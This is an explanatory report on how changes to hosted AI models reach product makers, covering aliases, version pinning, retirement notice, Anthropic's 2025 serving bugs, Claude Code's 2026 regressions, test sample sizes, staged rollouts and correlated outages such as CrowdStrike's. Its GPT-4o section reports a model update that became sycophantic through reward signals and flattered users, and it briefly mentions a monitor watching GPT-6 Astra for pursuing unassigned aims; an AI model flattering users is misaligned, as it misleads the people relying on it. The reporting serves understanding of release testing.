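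Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time. That will soon be impossible with Perspective API, which will run until 31 December 2026, with no direct help to migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They have also published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers will be able to consult those scores, but not score new text in the same way or check the old results.

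### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. The simplest approach is to run the old and new models together and combine their answers, but that requires keeping both in memory. Apple's MUSCLE avoids this by using the old model only during training.

MUSCLE applies to a common arrangement in which a developer adds an *adapter*, a small set of extra trained weights, to a general model for each task. When the general model changes, the developer first trains a new adapter in the ordinary way. MUSCLE then trains it further, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the adapted model predicts the correct next token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the new model, and if not, towards those of the old model, which may have predicted correctly.

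When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of all cases were negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Training with MUSCLE cut negative flips to 6.1% of cases and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. Imitating a very weak old model did damage. When the method was applied to an update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 3 points and removed only 2% of the negative flips. In one other update, negative flips became slightly more common. A developer also needs a separate adapter and training data with correct answers for every task. MUSCLE has not been shown to work when the new model splits text into tokens differently, and it may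 carry the old model's biases into the new one.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a new version should sometimes repeat the old one's mistakes, because users have learned to work around them. That is reasonable for harmless quirks, but much less so for an error that somebody has been trying to get fixed. A vendor with thousands of customers would also have to decide whose tasks to preserve, and it doesn't have the correct answers for most of their prompts, so it can't use them as tests.

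A product maker that reaches the model only through an API can't train it this way. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky requests back to the old model instead. They tried to predict negative flips from measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved, but no single measure worked best for every task and update. Many of the measures also need the model's internal values, which hosted models don't usually expose. The approach also depends on the vendor still offering the old version.

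## Does pinning a version keep behaviour fixed?

Tillhelp can avoid the sudden changes of an alias by *pinning* its product to a snapshot, which means writing that snapshot's identifier into its requests. The vendor should then keep the weights unchanged until it retires the snapshot. In the meantime, Tillhelp can try newer versions on its own test cases and choose when to switch.

OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends pinning model versions and running regular tests, and OpenAI says it does not change pinned models. When the company cut the price of o3 in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, wrote that the weights were the same and that OpenAI never silently changed models in the API, except for the alias chatgpt-4o-latest (quoted in Willison, 2025).

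### Names that move

A product maker first needs to know whether the model name in its code refers to a fixed snapshot, which the name's format doesn't reliably show. Anthropic's names for Claude 4.6 and later models have no date but still refer to fixed snapshots, according to Abraham and Bucknall. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 has no date either, but it is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI also switched its chat-latest alias to a new model four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. Few vendors publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

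The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek once upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to the same model, V2.5, and kept both names so that existing code would still run. A product maker that had picked deepseek-coder for programming work was then using a different model.

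Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, has an alias for each Gemini model that always points to the latest stable version. Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Even a date in the model's name may not guarantee that the version stays the same. In May 2025, Google reportedly redirected requests for a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version.

### What can change around a pinned model

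Pinning a version doesn't cover safety classifiers, a host's filters, routing or hardware, and it may not cover the code that prepares a model's input. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who send images to run their tests again.

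OpenAI also runs a monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra, its larger model. The monitor checks some of the model's work as an agent for signs that it is pursuing aims nobody gave it, and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made the monitor stricter, the monitor could interrupt a task that the same model had completed the day before.

A model's behaviour can also depend on which of the vendor's APIs receives the request. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* reports that fine-tuned models behaved differently, sometimes substantially, depending on whether requests went through OpenAI's new Responses API or the older Chat Completions API. The researchers suspected that only fine-tuned models were affected but had not verified this. A product maker can't always stay on an older API, because vendors retire APIs too. OpenAI shut down a third one, the Assistants API, in August 2026.

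Hosts also introduce differences. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate, which offers the strictest pinning in their sample, identifies each deployment by a *hash*, a code calculated from the contents, so a customer can later check that the files have not changed.

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

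In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changed and that every server ran the same software, so the company saw no way for drift to happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, three bugs outside the model file made Claude's answers worse while the models' names stayed the same.

The fullest account is Anthropic's own, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The first bug appeared on 5 August, when the router began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, staff made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet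 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers during the episode.

The router also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same servers. Suppose every conversation has ten messages and 16% of messages go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server for each message separately, about 83% of conversations (1 − 0.84¹⁰) would include at least one misrouted message. If it sent every message in a conversation to the same server, 16% of conversations would be entirely misrouted and the other 84% would be unaffected. This helps explain why some users complained loudly while others noticed nothing.

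The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of their answers, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

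The third bug was the hardest to find. Claude's software calculated the probability of each next token using 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to make them faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the top token altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it deployed new code that it believed fixed the cause, and removed the workaround.

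The workaround had also masked a deeper compiler bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. The fault could appear or vanish depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

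Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and took another two weeks to extend it to every platform. It reversed the faulty TPU setting on 2 September and the new sampling code between 4 and 12 September. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. This last change could slightly alter how a pinned model behaves. Claude chooses among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set threshold, often 0.99, and the exact method may include different tokens near the cut-off. McAllister suggests some customers might benefit from adjusting that threshold again.

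The problems took weeks to find for several reasons. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic ran standard tests and tried changes on small groups of users first, but it acknowledged that those tests missed the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble reproducing the faults. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

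Anthropic denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand, and the mechanisms it described support that denial. Pinning a version did not protect customers, but their choice of host made a large difference. The second and third bugs did not reach Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The routing bug peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service, and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Using three kinds of chip gives Anthropic more capacity but also more places where such faults can arise. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether that flexibility was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers.

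### How long a snapshot lasts

A pinned version eventually reaches its retirement date, when the vendor stops serving it. The notice that customers get depends on the company running the service:

| Service | Minimum notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly only 2 weeks for previews | Notice can be shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
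| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Each active model has a date before which it will not retire |
| Azure OpenAI | Depends on the model | Some models have a retirement date but no earlier deprecation period |
| Claude on Vertex AI, managed by Google | Google decides | Dates can differ from Anthropic's |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon decides | Dates can differ from the vendor's |

Vendors have sometimes given less notice than their own policies require. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but OpenAI's policy sets a minimum of six months for generally available models. The announcement gives no safety or compliance reason.

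Anthropic has shortened its notice period for retiring models. It promised six months' notice for most models in an older edition of its retirement page, *Model Deprecations*, whose latest entry is from September 2024. The dates in the current edition, *Model deprecations*, show that Anthropic still gave six months' notice for Opus 3 in June 2025, but only 76 days for Sonnet 3.5 that August and 60 days for Opus 4.5 in November 2026.

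A host can keep serving a model after its vendor stops. Besides the 143-day gap for Claude 3 Haiku, Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock served the March 2024 version of Cohere's Command R for 338 days after Cohere had stopped. Microsoft also keeps its own schedule for OpenAI's models. One version lists the date when a model closes to new customers separately from the date when it stops working.

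But companies between the vendor and the user can also drop a model early. GitHub removed GPT-4.1 from Copilot, its programming assistant, on 1 June 2026 (GitHub, *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026), more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date. The data company Snowflake planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on 1 May 2026, 45 days before Anthropic did. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* also lists OpenAI's two open-weight models, which customers could still run elsewhere.

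### The cost of moving

Once a model is retired, requests that name it fail. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them that existing workflows using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after 15 June 2026. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told customers to review their workflows and replace the models themselves. Anthropic's decision therefore created work for people who may never have dealt with Anthropic.

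Most of the work comes before that date. OpenAI advises product makers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and price. If Tillhelp has 1,000 test cases and someone needs two minutes to compare each pair of drafts, one round takes about 33 hours. Two more rounds after changes to the prompt would bring the total to 100 hours, not counting any changes to the code that reads the drafts.

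The code may also need work because newer models accept fewer settings. Many developers use *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, to make the output more consistent. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API returns an error if a request includes one.

Customers with fine-tuned models have a harder problem. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model along with the model it was built from. From 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down, even existing customers won't be able to create new fine-tuned models through the self-serve system. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o to write in its house style may have to reproduce that style with prompts alone.

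The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. Later that summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had promptly tested GPT-5.6 Sol then had to decide whether to test again before the shutdown. The replacement may also be guaranteed for only a short time. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 to customers leaving Opus 4.1 in August 2026, but guarantees it only until 28 May 2027, less than ten months later.

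### Why vendors don't keep every version

Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Its models are too large for a single chip, so each running copy occupies dozens of chips or more, however few people use it. If a set of chips can answer a million requests a day but an old model receives only 10,000, each answer takes up 100 times as much chip time as it would at full use. Keeping old versions also requires more testing, because a change to the serving software can break one model and leave another unharmed, as the compiler bug did.

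OpenAI has cited declining use, reliability and a simpler choice for developers as reasons for retiring old models. OpenAI's Sanders acknowledged in April 2025, in a comment Willison quotes, that no replacement could avoid every regression, especially with prompts developers had tuned to the old model's quirks. He said OpenAI generally did not want to force developers to change models every few months.

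Neither company treats retirement as deletion. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI (2026) says it temporarily brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after users objected to losing it. Some API customers can also keep using a model after its official shutdown by arranging *dedicated capacity*, which means machines reserved for them. A large company may find that cheaper than rebuilding its product, but a firm the size of Tillhelp would probably have to switch to another model.

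## Why do vendors' own tests miss bad updates?

Tillhelp can test a new model on only a thousand customer-service drafts, but the vendor has to judge each update for all its users, on tasks it has mostly never seen. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each released changes that made a popular product worse, and each published an account of what its tests had missed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new version had to pass. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to it at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block the launch. OpenAI also measured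 false claims and deception, but mostly to track long-term progress.

The last check was an *A/B test*. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old version on users' ratings, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how they used the product.

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

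HH was also *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. This came from its training by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and the update's other changes, including work on memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

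Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so the testers had only an impression to set against good scores and happy users, and OpenAI decided to launch.

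OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored the reaction for two days and changed the system prompt late Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started returning traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the faulty version for about two days before the first correction and about four before the rollback was complete.

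The version they got back, released in late March and known as GG, was itself too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The history also points to a weakness of A/B tests. They usually compare a candidate with the current version, so if a model becomes a little more flattering with each update, each test detects only the latest increase.

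### Claude Code in spring 2026

Part of the programming tool Claude Code is an ordinary program installed on the developer's machine. It assembles each request, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and sends it to a hosted Claude model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company says its API was not affected, so Tillhelp would have noticed nothing.

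| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Release with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 2.1.94 for some customers, 2.1.117 for others |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 2.1.101 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 2.1.116 |

The first change was deliberate. *Effort* is a setting that controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before checking back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. So the tests detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to customers.

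The company announced the new default in a message inside the program, and Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said users could opt out there. Most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, possibly because they were content or hadn't noticed. One developer who replied to Cherny had learned of the change only after the quality of his output collapsed and he lost perhaps a day's work.

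The second change was meant to save computing, but it contained a mistake. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a *cache*, so that the model can continue it with little computing. They discard the copy after a period without activity, and the next request then takes much more computing. Anthropic therefore decided to drop Claude's old reasoning from a session once it had been idle for more than an hour, so that there would be less to reprocess.

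The program was supposed to do this once, when the user returned. Instead, it made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The cache also stopped matching the shortened conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

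This bug got through several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by staff. After the complaints, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a line in the system prompt telling Claude to keep text between its actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline and released it with a new model, Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

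The corrections came in numbered releases of the installed program, so this was only partly a cloud update. A developer who had turned off automatic updates could still have had the reasoning bug after 10 April. But developers could see which version they had, which customers of a hosted model usually can't.

The version numbers and their release notes did not reveal every change. The notes for 2.1.101 in Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code list dozens of fixes, but none that matches the reasoning bug. The notes for 16 April mention Opus 4.7 and its new effort level, but not the instruction to write less. By Abraham and Bucknall's stricter definition, that instruction was a silent update until Anthropic published its account a week later.

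The release notes also differ from Anthropic's account of the first correction. Anthropic says it reversed the lower default on 7 April. The changelog records a return to high effort that day for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud host. But according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, individual Pro and Max subscribers moved from medium to high only with that version, which came out after 20 April. If the notes are accurate, many individual subscribers waited about two weeks longer than Anthropic's account suggests.

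### Where the tests fell short

OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three new changes gives the flattering answer an extra 2 points. With any one of the changes, the honest answer still scores 3 points higher, but with all three the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training starts to favour it.

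Testing the changes separately helps explain why the fault surprised OpenAI, but the company also evaluated the combined model before launch. The lack of a sycophancy test better explains why the fault got through. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did, so a larger one would only have made OpenAI more confident in launching.

Anthropic's instruction to write less also caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, which made the cause harder to find, because a developer whose results got worse on 17 April could easily blame the new model by mistake. The March release that lowered the effort setting also moved people who had pinned the older Opus 4 or 4.1 to Opus 4.6, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Those on Max or Team plans got a different model and a lower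 effort setting at the same time.

Many of Anthropic's staff used a version of the program for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Testing the public version did not solve the problem, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

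The bug also affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. He is a heavy user and may not be typical, but a programming agent is meant for long tasks that people leave and come back to, so a test suite that used only fresh sessions would miss an important part of its use.

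The three changes affected different people at different times, so the complaints did not point to one fault. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, as it had with the infrastructure faults of 2025. Users tried to measure the decline themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and research it less.

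Such audits have limits. In response to one detailed analysis, Cherny pointed out that Claude Code no longer saved reasoning text in transcripts by default, so missing text did not prove that Claude was thinking less. He also said that the model had set the length of its own reasoning since February.

Anthropic was slow to tell users what it had found. When a reporter asked about the complaints, the company pointed to Cherny's 6 March post about the effort setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). That article appeared on 16 April, six days after Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug.

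### How many cases a test needs

Even a test that measures the right thing can miss a small decline if it has too few cases. Suppose the old version succeeds on a proportion p₁ of cases and the new one on p₂, and the vendor tests each on a separate random sample. The standard formula for the number of cases needed per version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on the *significance level*, the chance of reporting a difference when the versions are equally good. For a level of 5%, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

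Suppose success falls from 80% to 77%. The first factor is about 7.85, the bracketed expression is 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371, and the squared difference is 0.0009, so the vendor needs about 2,940 cases for each version. With only 500 per version, it would detect the decline about one time in five. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

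Anthropic's 3% drop may have been easier or harder to detect than this, since the company does not state the starting score, the number of cases, or whether it means 3 percentage points. But the example shows how several weeks of testing can miss a change that does real damage.

A vendor can reduce the number of cases it needs by giving both versions the same questions. This *paired* comparison removes the variation that arises because some questions are easy for both versions and others are hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing because it makes a test more sensitive without requiring more answers. The expression in square brackets then becomes D − (p₁ − p₂)², where D is the drift statistic. If 6.5% of cases go from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, D is 10%, and about 865 shared cases are enough.

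Teams that test two models on the same cases can still miscalculate how many cases they need. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a team needs 1,028 paired cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 60%. A common shortcut takes the sample size that a calculator gives for a single group and reduces it to allow for the correlation between the two models. This leaves out half of the variation, so it gives half the correct number. A team that used the shortcut would believe it had an 80% chance of detecting the difference but would have only about a 51% chance.

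These calculations also treat every case as independent. A vendor learns less from ten answers in one conversation than from ten in separate conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives versions of its sample-size formula that adjust for this clustering.

Knowing which sessions a fault affects helps a vendor most in detecting it. Suppose a bug like the one in Claude Code affects the 10% of sessions that have been idle for an hour, and cuts their success rate from 80% to 50%. Overall success falls to 77%, and the vendor needs about 2,940 sessions per version to detect the change. If it tests only the idle sessions, it needs about 36 per version.

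### Releasing to a few people first

In a *staged rollout*, the vendor sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product handles 100,000 requests a day, the vendor can tell whether each one succeeded, and the new version succeeds 77% of the time instead of 80%. The vendor compares 2,940 requests handled by the new version with an equal number handled by the old one, then needs two days to check the result and withdraw the update.

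| Share of traffic on the new version | Time to collect 2,940 cases | Answers from the new version before withdrawal | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 days | 4,940 | 148 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 22,940 | 688 |
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 102,940 | 3,088 |

The smallest rollout, to 1% of users, causes about a twentieth as many extra failures as the largest, but takes 50 times as long to produce the same evidence. The vendor could cut that wait almost in half by comparing the new version with all the traffic still on the old one. But if the update is good, 99% of users go without it during the wait. A slow rollout is therefore much better suited to a change of tone or an attempt to reduce computing use than to an urgent safety correction.

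Detecting rare harms requires much larger samples. If a new version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 2,940 conversations has only about a 25% chance of containing one. The vendor would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and a person or program would still have to recognise the answer as dangerous.

Other faults take time to appear, and sending more traffic to the update doesn't reveal them any sooner. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy a week of praise and only later regret a decision based on it. Vendors can allow for this with a *soak period*, holding a change at a limited stage while they watch for delayed problems. OpenAI completed the April rollout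 in about a day, then took another two days to recognise the problem.

### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

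There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy in A/B testing, the stage HH had passed because people liked it. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance with its October safety update, according to an addendum to the system card. The sycophancy scores are OpenAI's own measurements, but before April 2025 its release process had no sycophancy test.

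It is less clear whether testers' doubts can now stop a launch, but a harmless fault in later models shows why those doubts still matter. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began habitually using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation flagged this, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when complaints that the model was too familiar led staff to count its verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

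OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the others. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused text written by its models as training data. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. That was a reasonable response to a harmless habit. A test for sycophancy could not have found the habit. OpenAI says that the investigation also produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour.

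The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily use was also part of the reason HH had won its A/B test.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent would get soak periods and gradual rollouts. The company also promised to improve its automated code review, because Opus 4.7 had found the reasoning bug when staff gave it the faulty change and the related code, while Opus 4.6 had not. That result is encouraging, but the test covered a single bug that Anthropic already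 knew about, and the company doesn't say how many false alarms the review would raise on sound code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and that the team said nobody kept a complete mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anthropic uses code review heavily, but the team acknowledged that it still lacked one of the controls it wanted.

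InfoQ reports that one user said the instructions to write less were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. He quoted the words "short and concise", which are not from the instruction that set word limits, so he may have found a different instruction.

Customers can't easily check Anthropic's promises about soak periods and staff use of the public version. Anthropic was already releasing some features gradually before it made those promises. On 16 April, the day it released the instruction to write less, its changelog listed a Windows tool as "progressively rolling out", but left out the share of users who had it and what would make Anthropic stop the rollout.

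## What happens when one change reaches every customer at once?

A bad update that gets past a vendor's tests can harm thousands of products on the same day, even if their makers have nothing in common except the vendor. Such failures are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to happen together. Correlation makes the worst years much worse without changing the average number of products that fail per year.

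### A thousand products

Suppose a thousand products each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, an average of 10 products fail each year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3. Now suppose the products all use one model, and only a fault in the model can break them. The average is still 10, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing fails, and in the other year all thousand products fail.

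Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If N products each fail with probability p, and every pair of products has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is:

Variance = N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The correlation ρ is 0 if the faults are independent and 1 if the products always fail together.

| Source of the 1% risk | Correlation | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
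|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each product's own faults | 0 | 10 | 3.1 | Practically zero |
| Half own faults, half a shared fault | 0.5 | 10 | 70 | 0.5% |
| One shared fault | 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 10.4, because the formula multiplies the correlation by the number of other products.

Tillhelp's own risk is 1% in every row, so it has no reason from these figures alone to avoid a popular model. The difference matters more to people who depend on many products. A shop whose assistant fails can switch to a competing assistant, unless that one uses the same model.

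### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software works like an antivirus program. The company sends detection rules from the cloud to an installed program called the *sensor*. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but that choice did not apply to the rules.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. This type defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests also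 used wildcards in that field. The new type passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released four such rules by late April without trouble.

On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release approved them, because it was also written as if the sensor supplied 21 values. When sensors tried to read the missing value, they read past the end of their data. Part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

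CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still widespread, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. One of them, Delta Air Lines, later sued CrowdStrike.

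Withdrawing the rules protected machines that had not yet received them, but it did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for manual repairs and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

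### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. It uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that the model should consider. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

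The outage began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC, according to Cloudflare (2025). The query that built the file requested a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, its results also included a second database, which produced duplicate entries. The software that read the file could handle at most 200 features. About 60 were in use, but the duplicates pushed the list past the limit and the software crashed. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although a list of 60 would have to more than triple to exceed 200. Visitors to many websites got error pages.

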